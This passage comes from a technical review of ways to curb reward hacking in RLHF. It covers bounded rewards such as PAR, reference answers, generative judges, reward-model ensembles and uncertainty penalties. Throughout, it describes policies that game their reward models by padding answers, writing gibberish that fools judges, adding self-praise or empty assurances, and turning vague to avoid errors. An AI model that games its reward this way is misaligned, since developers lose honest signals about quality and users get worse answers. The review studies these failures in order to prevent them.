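| 6 | −1.34 | 0.982 | −1.64 | 0 |
| 7 | −0.45 | 0.993 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 8 | +0.45 | 0.998 | +0.68 | 0 |
| 9 | +1.34 | 0.999 | +0.91 | 0 |

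With win-or-lose rewards, all four messages earn 1 and none has an advantage. The group contributes no gradient, so it doesn't push the policy to pad its messages further. The sigmoid doesn't have this effect in standard GRPO. The four probabilities differ by less than 0.02, but GRPO divides their differences from the mean by their standard deviation of 0.007, which makes the differences large again. The resulting advantages span 2.56, nearly as much as the 2.68 that raw scores give.

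*Pref-GRPO* (2025), a study of image generation, calls this amplification "illusory advantage" and links it to reward hacking. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both the judged quality and the variety of answers on non-verifiable tasks with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Without the division, the advantages in the example above would range from −0.011 to +0.006, so the group would hardly affect the policy. A developer who wants the sigmoid's leveling off to affect training therefore has to drop the division, as Dr. GRPO does.

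A win-or-lose reward also gives no gradient when every answer loses. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes this as its most frequently repeated failure and recommends continuous rewards wherever possible. However, nearly all the book's runs used rewards that a program could check. Partial credit on such tasks usually reflects real progress, but a slightly higher score from a learned model may not.

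*Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, even when they rank good answers above bad ones. Its remedy is to sort answers into discrete levels of reward using Monte Carlo dropout, which scores the same answer repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off. Training on these levels led to less reward hacking and better policies than training on the original scores. Unlike a single pass mark, several levels can still separate a poor answer from a very poor one.

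### Bounded rewards in PPO

PPO doesn't compare answers within a group, so subtracting the reference score can matter there. It removes the arbitrary constant in each prompt's raw scores, which PPO's value model would otherwise have to predict. The sigmoid then keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so the value model doesn't have to predict extreme numbers.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call this combination Preference As Reward (PAR). They sample M reference answers from the model that the policy started from and average the probabilities of beating them:

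$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO on about 33,000 examples, using a reward model that was right on about 70% of test pairs. They compared PAR with the raw score and seven other methods, several of which also rescale or limit the reward. After one pass through the data, a separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model. The win rates below are corrected for answer length.

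| Reward | Win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid, with a high reference score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The policy trained on the raw score became almost useless. In a similar run on other data, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a trip to Las Vegas. The policy wrote at length about beaches, resorts and snorkelling but did not compare the prices.

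Much of PAR's benefit seems to come from limiting the reward, since rescaling rewards by their minimum and maximum did nearly as well without any reference answer. In a second pass through the data, however, the win rate of the policy trained with rescaled rewards declined, while PAR's stayed high. Clipping failed even though it also limits the reward, perhaps because its limits follow the running mean and so rise with the scores. The logarithm of the sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so a very bad answer can still produce a huge negative reward.

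Applying the sigmoid to the raw score, without subtracting a reference score, did substantially worse than PAR with a single reference. The policy starts out writing answers much like the references, so the subtraction places its early scores on the steepest part of the sigmoid, where it can learn fastest. One reference worked about as well as ten, so the method needn't take much extra compute.

Fu and colleagues also found direct evidence that very high scores are less reliable. They compared the reward model's predicted probability that the policy's answer would beat the reference with how often DeepSeek-V3 preferred the policy's answer. The two agreed fairly well up to a probability of about 0.8, or a lead of log 4 (about 1.4 points) over the reference. Above that, a higher score was a poor guide to quality. This suggests that the sigmoid levels off too late, because its slope at a lead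 of 1.4 points is still 64% of its maximum. Fu and colleagues consider how quickly the reward should level off an open question.

They support the method with a proof that the variance of the return, the total reward that the value model has to predict, is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards slightly less weight. They set γ to 0.999, so the bound is one million, far too loose to explain anything. A simpler argument gives a more useful bound. Leaving aside the KL penalty, PAR gives one reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each answer, so its variance can't exceed 0.25. The value model's measured errors were indeed smaller and steadier with PAR than with raw scores.

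### A smaller effect in GRPO

Fu and colleagues also tested PAR on Anthropic's dialogue data, using four starting models and several training algorithms. With PPO and raw scores, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model began to exploit the reward after about 1,500 steps, and its win rate later fell to zero. The same model remained stable with PAR. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model improved steadily with either reward, so some models seem much less prone to the failure than others.

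PAR made less difference with GRPO. Between about step 1,700 and step 4,200, the win rate of a Llama model fell from 0.68 to 0.52 with raw scores. With PAR, the win rate also fell while the reward kept rising, but it ended higher, at 0.62. On the Qwen model, raw scores finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues conclude that PAR helps mainly by stabilising the value model, which GRPO doesn't have. Another possible reason is that their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the differences that the sigmoid shrinks. Running GRPO with PAR but without the division would help separate these explanations.

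Fu and colleagues report that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint, the saved version of the policy with the highest win rate. Its main benefit is that the policy stays good for longer. A developer who can't measure quality may value this, because stopping training at slightly the wrong time does less harm. In their runs, the training reward also levelled off while the win rate was still high, which gave a usable signal to stop.

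These results come from judge models, with one small check by people. Two of the researchers compared 200 answers from a policy trained with PAR against reference answers. One preferred the policy's answer 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, while the judge model chose it 68.5% of the time. The judge's average is therefore reassuring, but each researcher agreed with the judge on only about three quarters of the individual pairs.

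### How good the reference should be

A win-or-lose reward is informative only if the policy sometimes beats the reference and sometimes doesn't. Let w be the probability that an answer wins, and assume the answers in a group are independent. The chance that a group of G answers contains both wins and losses is then

$$1 - w^G - (1-w)^G$$

If w is the chance that an answer beats the reference, a group of eight answers has a 99% chance of containing both wins and losses when w is 0.5, but a 34% chance when w is 0.05 or 0.95. When w is 0.01, more than nine groups in ten are wasted because all their answers get the same result.

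In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) tested references of different quality. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model, mainly with PPO, to write long articles and stories. A judge model scored each answer 1 for beating the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The judge tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the researchers always put the trained model's answer second to make winning harder.

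| Source of the reference answers | Score on WritingBench |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 |
| The policy's own starting model | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available answer to each prompt | 82.51 |

With the best available answers as references, the policy ended up worse than before training. Lei and colleagues explain that it rarely won early on, and that such sparse rewards destabilised training. When the references came from its own starting model, the policy soon won almost every comparison and had no more reward to gain. The evidence against strong references is much better than the evidence against weak ones. The policy trained against its starting model's answers scored only 0.18 points lower than the one trained against Qwen-Plus's answers, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated evaluations.

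Very strong references may also encourage reward hacking, because more of the policy's wins then come from the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge gives a win to every answer that is better than the reference and to 5% of those that are worse. About 5% of wins are undeserved if half of the policy's answers are truly better, but 71% are undeserved if only 2% are. GRPO makes this worse because a single win in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.65. A policy that can't yet write a better condolence message than the reference would learn mostly from messages that the judge wrongly preferred.

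To keep the difficulty right, Lei and colleagues gave each prompt a series of references in increasing order of quality. Whenever the policy beat one, it faced the next. This raised the average over three writing benchmarks from 82.17 before training to 84.49, compared with 83.41 for references in no particular order. However, a single lucky or undeserved win moves a prompt up to a stronger reference, and it never moves back down. A win-or-lose reward also gives nothing extra for lengthening an answer that already wins, but each time the reference gets stronger, a policy that has started to win by padding could gain more reward by padding further.

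Zhang and colleagues chose references of middling quality for the final version of Echo-N1. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies at several quality levels and used those it had rated 3 out of 5. They also dropped prompts on which the policy already reliably beat the reference. The WorldPM comparison instead used high-scoring answers from the preference data as references, so the delay of about 1,000 samples might have been different with references that were easier to beat.

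### References from the same group

A developer can take references from the policy's own current answers instead of choosing them in advance. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for creative writing in Chinese. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt, the algorithm picks one at random as the reference, and a generative judge compares every answer with it. An answer earns +1 if it wins and −1 otherwise. The algorithm uses these scores directly as the advantages, without dividing by the standard deviation. The researchers had considered using the best answer from an earlier round as the reference, but the policy would soon have surpassed it.

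The four messages in the earlier example have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 8. If the one that scores 8 is the reference, all four earn −1, and the method discards the group as too one-sided. Averaged over the other three possible references, the advantages are −1, −0.33, +0.33 and +1. They depend only on each message's rank, so raising the top score from 8 to 80 would not change them.

However, this method does not stop answers from growing longer, so the judge has to. The reference improves with the policy, so about half of the answers always win. The reference also gets longer with the policy, so if the judge slightly prefers longer answers, training will keep favouring the longest in each group, however long they have all become.

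In one experiment, a judge that compared each answer with a reference answer seems to have limited the growth in length. Jia and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice, once with their method and once with a scalar reward model and ordinary GRPO. On a set of creative-writing prompts, the mean length was 1,292 with their method and 1,872 with the scalar model. About three fifths of the difference was text in which the policy explained how well its answer met the user's request. This text averaged 58 with their method and 417 with the scalar model, and it often praised answers that did not do what the user had asked.

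Some of the scalar-trained policy's answers became gibberish early in training. Yet the policy scored 8.87 out of 10 on WritingBench, while the policy trained with the generative judge scored 8.29. Jia and colleagues also had a separate reward model, fitted to people's preferences on their own test prompts, which gave the scalar-trained policy 2.83 and the other policy 3.84. Lei and colleagues used WritingBench to compare references, so the differences of a point or two that they found may not reflect what readers would notice.

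The advantage was much smaller when training started from a model that had already learned to write from examples. People compared the results on 166 prompts and preferred the policy trained with the generative judge on 28 and the scalar-trained policy on 18. They rated the other 120 pairs equal. This difference could easily arise by chance.

Similar methods also control length explicitly. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, compare each answer with another from the same group and give +2 for a win and −2 for a loss. They observed that policies still tended to become wordy in short pieces, such as greetings, and to include too little content in long ones, so they subtract up to 5 points for a length outside the desired range, more than the 4 points that separate a win from a loss. *SERL* (2025) rewards each answer by the share of comparisons it wins against the rest of its group.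 To counter length bias, it counts only comparisons between answers of similar length and gives shorter winners more credit.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes another problem when rewards depend on the rest of the group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with only two answers, the division preserves only which one earned more. With larger groups, it can change the final policy. In one setting with groups of four and a reward that favoured diverse answers, the balance between two answers settled at 0.686 instead of 0.875. The researchers left the division out of their own methods, as did Jia and colleagues, but Wei and colleagues kept it.

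### Generative and scalar reward models

In both *Echo-N1* and *Writing-Zero*, the less accurate reward model gave the better training run. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues' generative judge picked the preferred text in 57.5% of held-out creative writing pairs, while their scalar model did so in 64.7%. On everyday texts such as messages to friends, the generative judge scored 54.8% and the scalar model 62.8%. The generative judge was trained on only about 10,000 pairs and the scalar model on 200,000. The researchers had to stop training the generative judge early because the training had become too slow.

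Accuracy on held-out pairs is an imperfect guide here too, because the policy may move towards text that is rare in the data. A judge that writes out its criteria first may detect that a story ends with a page of self-praise, while a scalar model may have learned only that longer texts tend to win. This could plausibly explain the difference, but neither study isolates it. In both, the generative judge compared two answers and gave a win or a loss, whereas GRPO used the scalar model's raw score directly. When Zhang and colleagues gave WorldPM a reference and win-or-lose rewards as well, hacking also began later, so the form of the reward probably explains part of the difference.

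Lei and colleagues test the comparison more cleanly because they used a language model as the judge in both conditions. The policy scored 84.50 on WritingBench when the judge rated each answer separately and 86.98 when the judge compared each answer with a reference. Comparing answers with a reference therefore seems to help even when the judge is generative, as far as that benchmark can be trusted.

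Generative judges can be hacked too. When Zhang and colleagues used leading general-purpose models to judge whether replies sounded human, the reward kept rising while the policy produced strange text that fooled the judges. The researchers then trained two judges of their own, one given only the reply and the other also given the preceding conversation. The reply-only judge was slightly more accurate on ordinary test cases (90.8% against 89.5%) and far more accurate on a collection of replies that had fooled earlier judges (90.6% against 31.3%). But using it in training led to severe reward hacking, with replies that sounded natural but made no sense in context. The judge given the conversation worked better in training despite its lower scores, because it could detect replies that ignored the user's last message.

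*MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on the reasoning model of that name, found that generative reward models can also favour long answers. Correcting the reward model before training often failed to prevent this, even when offline tests had shown no sign of the problem. The developers instead monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the reward model whenever answers grew without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning. Such gains are much harder to measure without an answer key.

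## Combining several reward models and penalising disagreement

A second reward model can sometimes reveal a mistaken score, whereas a reference answer can only limit what a policy gains from it. If one model gives a garbled condolence message a high score and four others give it a low one, the high score is probably an error. Developers therefore sometimes train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores into one reward. Some combining rules, called conservative objectives, lower an answer's reward when the models disagree about it, which works only as long as the models make different mistakes.

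### Three rules for combining scores

Suppose k reward models score the same answer, and r_i is the score from model i. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn the scores into a single reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \left(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\right)^2$$

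The second rule, worst-case optimization, keeps only the lowest score. The third, uncertainty-weighted optimization, subtracts λ times the variance of the scores. In the invented example below, five models score three condolence messages, and λ is 0.5.

| Message | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 4, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Short and kind | 2.2, 1.8, 2.0, 2.4, 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
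| Overlong | 3, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1, 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

A policy trained on the first model alone would learn to write gibberish, but the gibberish comes last under all three rules. Its scores have a variance of 1.84, so the third rule deducts 0.92 points. The overlong message still comes first under every rule, because all five models overrate it. Its scores have a variance of only 0.02, so the third rule deducts 0.01 points.

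One sufficiently wrong model can still dominate the mean, so the mean is not a conservative rule. If the first model gave the gibberish 14 points instead of 4, the mean would rise to 3.4 and the gibberish would win. The minimum would stay at 0, and the variance rule would give −10.7.

The two conservative rules also need the models' scores to share a common zero, which Bradley–Terry training does not provide. Suppose the fourth model adds 10 points to every answer to this prompt. The means of all three messages rise by 2, so their ranking by mean does not change. But the minimum for the gibberish rises from 0 to 1, because the fourth model's low score no longer sets it. The variance rule now gives the gibberish −2.72 and the overlong message −3.21, so it prefers the gibberish. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a small penalty to reward-model training that fixes the zero.

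### Tests with a gold model

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model, which labelled the training data for much smaller proxies. Human raters in such studies usually agree only 60–75% of the time, so the researchers also ran a version with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

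In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy labels. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under the mean rule, but not under the two conservative rules within the range tested.

PPO was a harder test, and without a KL penalty the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not prevent it. With a penalty coefficient of 0.01, they prevented it over 3,000 training steps with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, and its final gold score was then much lower.

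These experiments are good evidence that the decline began later, because Coste and colleagues plotted the gold score against KL divergence throughout each run. Their other comparisons show only the final gold score after a fixed amount of optimization. In those, using an ensemble added to the gains from larger reward models and more data, and four or five members did better than three. A higher final score could mean that the decline began later, that it was less steep, or that the policy improved faster at the start.

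During PPO with noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20% under the variance rule. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards answers that some models scored too highly, and the variance penalty largely prevented this.

The set-up probably favoured the ensembles. Randomly flipped labels make a reward model less accurate without favouring any particular kind of answer, whereas human raters may consistently prefer long answers. Answers were also limited to 256 tokens, so they had little room to grow extremely long.

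### How strong the penalty should be

Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, offer a way to choose it, with one formula that covers all three rules:

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right] = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

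We can derive the formula by imagining an opponent who chooses how much weight each model's score gets and wants the total to be as low as possible. The total is the weighted average score plus β points for every nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The formula gives the lowest total the opponent can reach, which requires weights proportional to e^(−r_i/β). For the gibberish with β = 1, the weight of the model that gave 4 points falls from 20% to under 1%, and the weight of the model that gave 0 rises to 47%. The resulting reward is 0.86.

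If β is very large, the penalty for changing the weights keeps them equal, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears, so all the weight goes to the lowest score and the formula gives the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, the variance rule is an approximation and can be a bad one. The table shows the reward for the gibberish.

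| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 0.06 | −21.6 |

A reward of −21.6 can't be a sensible worst case when every model gave the message at least 0. Hahami and colleagues warn about this, but still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score and a handful of models represents the whole distribution poorly. Even the variance is hard to estimate from five models, with a typical error of about 71%.

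For simplicity, they set β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty, though they note that the two numbers serve different purposes and need not match. The last row of the table shows why a developer should be careful about setting them equal. Singhal and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.04, and at that value the variance rule would penalise even mild disagreement severely. But with a strong KL penalty, the formula hardly differs from the mean.

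The derivation also shows that uncertainty alone doesn't justify a penalty. When Hahami and colleagues used Bayesian inference to handle the uncertain reward, instead of assuming an opponent, they got the same formula with the signs reversed, β log E[exp(r/β)]. This version rewards disagreement and would give the gibberish 2.55 points at β = 1. Developers penalise disagreement because training tends to push the policy towards overrated answers, which makes high disputed scores more suspect than low ones. The work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't establish which rule delays reward hacking longest.

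### Results with human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text each model learned from. They then fine-tuned each model on preference data with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

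The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At three billion parameters, their accuracy on pairs of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining agreed more often, including on answers that they scored higher than the other models did.

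Ensembles therefore worked better when their members were pretrained with different seeds. When ensembles of the largest reward models picked summaries of online posts by the mean rule, their choices beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time with different pretraining seeds and 87.3% with different fine-tuning seeds. Single models averaged 85.3%. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, which measure only the quality of the final choice.

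The reinforcement learning results are more informative about when reward hacking begins. Policies that drifted far enough got lower scores from the larger reward model even as their own reward rose. This happened with single reward models and often with ensembles that shared their pretraining. With ensembles whose members had different pretraining, it happened only when the members were of the smallest size. However, a second judge, which had not seen the preference data, found more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. Each policy in this comparison had trained roughly to convergence under a different KL penalty. The results therefore suggest that an ensemble with varied pretraining lets a policy drift further before quality falls, but they don't show how many training steps that takes.

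Eisenstein and colleagues found that the choice of rule mattered less than it did in the work of Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the others. They also tried the median and a rule that subtracts the standard deviation instead of the variance.

They then looked for changes in the answers that no member of the ensemble had penalised. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds, about half of the policy's answers were lists, as also happened after training against three of the members individually. On the summarisation task, the policy's summaries doubled in length, although preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones. The longest sequence that a summary shared with the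 original post also doubled.

A third task rewarded summaries for being consistent with the source text. The policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. Ensembles helped little here. The researchers think all the reward models led the policy to the same simple strategy.

### Why the models agree far from their data

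Reward models in an ensemble often disagree about answers that are hard to judge, such as two decent summaries with different strengths. They may agree much more about an answer unlike anything in their training data. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research which found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it for examples far from the training data. A policy can shift towards answers that are far from the training data, where all the reward models extend the same pattern too far.

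As an invented example, suppose five reward models are trained on messages of 50 to 250 tokens, in which longer messages are slightly better. Each model learns to score messages in proportion to their length, at 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 points per 100 tokens. At 200 tokens, the mean score is 2.0 and the variance is 0.02. At 1,000 tokens, the mean is 10 and the variance is 0.5. The variance has grown 25-fold, but with λ at 0.5 the deduction is only 0.25 points, so the reward rises from 1.99 to 9.75.

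If L is the length in hundreds of tokens, the reward under the variance rule is

$$L - 0.5 \times 0.005\,L^2$$

which peaks at L = 200, or 20,000 tokens. Under the minimum rule the reward never stops rising, because even the most sceptical model adds 0.90 points per 100 tokens. The five lines are close together because the same data determined all of them. More comparisons of short messages would bring them closer still, without showing whether a message of 1,000 tokens is any good.

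Real reward models are not linear, and Zhao and colleagues found that, on one set of dialogues, the reward for length flattens early. But the summaries that doubled in length suggest that something similar happens in practice. Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same weakness in other methods that don't measure how far an answer is from the training data. One of these is Monte Carlo dropout, which *Discretizing Reward Models* uses to sort answers into levels.

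### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble can help when its members' errors are correlated. Let σ² be the variance of each model's error, and let ρ be the average correlation between the errors of two models. If the scores share a common zero, then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\rho\right) \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}(1-\rho)$$

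where disagreement is the variance of the scores around their mean. The two quantities always add up to σ². Averaging removes the part of the error that shows up as disagreement and leaves the rest. The table gives the values for five models with σ² = 1.

| Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
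| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

As the reward models' errors become more alike, their mean becomes less reliable and they disagree less. A developer who takes low disagreement as a sign of safety will therefore be most confident when the ensemble is least useful. The last column gives the equivalent number of independent models, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), which can never exceed 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, even 100 reward models are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones.

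Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone, much as Moya and colleagues proved for the record of a training run. The five scores for the overlong message average 3.0, which is equally consistent with a true quality of 3 that the models score nearly correctly and a true quality of 1 that every model overrates by about 2 points.

Measuring the shared error therefore requires an outside measure of quality, such as a gold model. But if that measure has random errors, they look exactly like an error that all the reward models share. Two outside measures with independent errors would solve this. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining an exact checker with a separate judge, but condolence messages have no exact checker.

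For best-of-n sampling, they bound the amount by which the ensemble overstates the quality of the answer it picks. Apart from any constant offset for the prompt, the expected overstatement is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

where v is the variance of the mean's error, provided that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. With σ² = 1 and n = 64, the bound is 2.9 points for a single model and 1.3 for five independent ones. For five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 2.2. The bound can still hold when each new answer depends on the scores of earlier ones, but only if the errors stay as small as before. A policy that moves to ever longer answers may well break that condition.

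Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result for the policy itself. Suppose each reward model comes from a separate training run, and the policy exactly optimises the RLHF objective for the mean of n such models. As n grows, the policy's expected gold reward approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all possible runs. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling n halves it. If the runs' errors cancel out on average, the policy becomes as good as one trained on the gold reward, but if the runs share a preference for long answers, the policy converges to one with the same preference.

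The theorem is of little help in working out how many models a developer needs. Its guarantee includes a constant that can be as large as e^(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest score in absolute value and β is the KL coefficient. With scores of up to 3 points and β at 0.04, this upper limit exceeds 10^66. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran no experiments with ensembles, so the theorem is mainly useful for showing what a larger ensemble can't fix.

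### Judges from different model families

If shared training causes shared errors, judges from different companies might do better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tried this on GSM8K, which has an answer key for measuring true accuracy. They asked a judge model whether each answer was correct and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model that judged its own answers improved from about 30% accuracy to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when trained on the answer key.

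When training continued for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to add empty assurances that it was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four judges: the policy and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. This smoothed the reward curve, but accuracy again collapsed late in training because the policy found phrases that most of the judges scored highly.

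Averaging log-probabilities is a fairly conservative rule, because one very low probability pulls the score down sharply. If three judges assign "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth assigns it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.29. The collapse therefore suggests that the judges shared weaknesses. It also fits Zhou's finding that wrong answers which fool one company's judge often fool judges from other companies.

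Giving the judge a small amount of outside information worked better than adding more judges. When the prompt to the judge included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. The researchers had an answer key for this task, but a developer training a model to write condolence messages would have to use human judgements, which may also favour length.

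### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Large ensembles also take a lot of compute, since every member has to score every answer. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs that need less. The members can share one large network and differ only in the final scoring layer, or each can have its own small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter. Developers can also average the weights of several reward models into one, but then they can no longer measure disagreement between the members. Members in the first two designs have even more in common than separately fine-tuned models do.

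Another approach estimates uncertainty from one reward model by checking whether an answer resembles its training data. This could flag an answer that every member of an ensemble would overrate. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the list of numbers e that a reward model computes for an answer just before the final score. Their uncertainty estimate is

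$$U = b\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}$$

where M sums up these lists for all the answers in the preference data, and b sets the level of confidence. Suppose e has only two numbers. The first varies a lot in the data and has an entry of 100 in M, while the second hardly varies and has an entry of 4. With b = 1, an answer with e = (2, 0) has an uncertainty of 0.2, and one with e = (0, 2) has an uncertainty of 1. If the policy pushes the second number up to 6, the uncertainty rises to 3. The formal justification assumes an infinitely wide network, so its value in practice depends on experiments.

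Zhang, Ton and colleagues tested the estimate with a gold model of 13 billion parameters and a proxy of seven billion. As PPO training went on, the uncertainty rose along with the gap between proxy and gold rewards on both dialogue and summarisation datasets. On the summarisation data, the disagreement among three reward models of three billion parameters each, together roughly as large as the proxy, did not rise steadily with the gap, and using five models didn't help.

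They then built the estimate into a training method called AdvPO. It trains the policy on

$$\hat{\phi}^{\top} g - b\sqrt{g^{\top} M^{-1} g}$$

with the usual KL penalty. Here φ̂ stands for the weights of the final scoring layer, and g is the average e of the policy's answers minus the average e of a set of reference answers. The first term is the policy's average lead over the references. The second is the uncertainty of that lead, so AdvPO makes one deduction for the policy as a whole. The variance rule instead assumes the worst about each answer separately, even when no single error in the reward model could make all of those answers bad at once. The researchers prove that AdvPO is the less pessimistic of the two.

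The gold reward eventually fell on both datasets with ordinary PPO but stayed high with AdvPO, which is evidence that AdvPO delayed reward hacking. The AdvPO policies also stayed closer to their starting point, so slower drift may explain part of the delay.

The researchers repeated the comparison with reward models trained on human preferences, and had GPT-4 and human labellers judge the results. AdvPO's summaries won 75% of comparisons with ordinary PPO and lost 18%. Against summaries from a policy trained with a three-model ensemble and a variance penalty, they won 77% and lost 20%. The margins were much smaller on dialogue, where AdvPO won 31% of comparisons with PPO, lost 20% and tied the rest. These win rates measure only the final policies. Much of the advantage on summaries came from the reference answers, since AdvPO with references beat AdvPO without them by 74% to 17%.

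Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead measure unfamiliarity by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the policy. A large prediction error means the answer is probably unusual, so they subtract a multiple of the error from the reward. In best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, accuracy with the ordinary reward model peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. With the penalty, it peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512.

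In one of their examples, which involves length, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer first among 1,000 answers to a word problem. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. That answer also ignored the required format, which may be why it looked unusual. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct answer from 976th place to first.

The penalty has a drawback for writing tasks. It favours typical answers, so it could remove the most original and personal stories or condolence messages. Typicality is a useful sign on reasoning problems, where an odd answer is often wrong. On the hardest benchmark, accuracy at n = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with reward and penalty combined, and 22.1% when Yu and colleagues ignored the reward and picked the most typical answer. They tested only tasks with checkable answers and did not train a policy with the penalty.

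*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes a version for GRPO. The reward model predicts a range for each score, and training multiplies the answer's advantage by

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where the noise variance comes from the width of the range, and the signal variance is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise. If the signal variance is 4, an answer with a noise variance of 1 keeps 80% of its advantage, and one with a noise variance of 36 keeps 10%.

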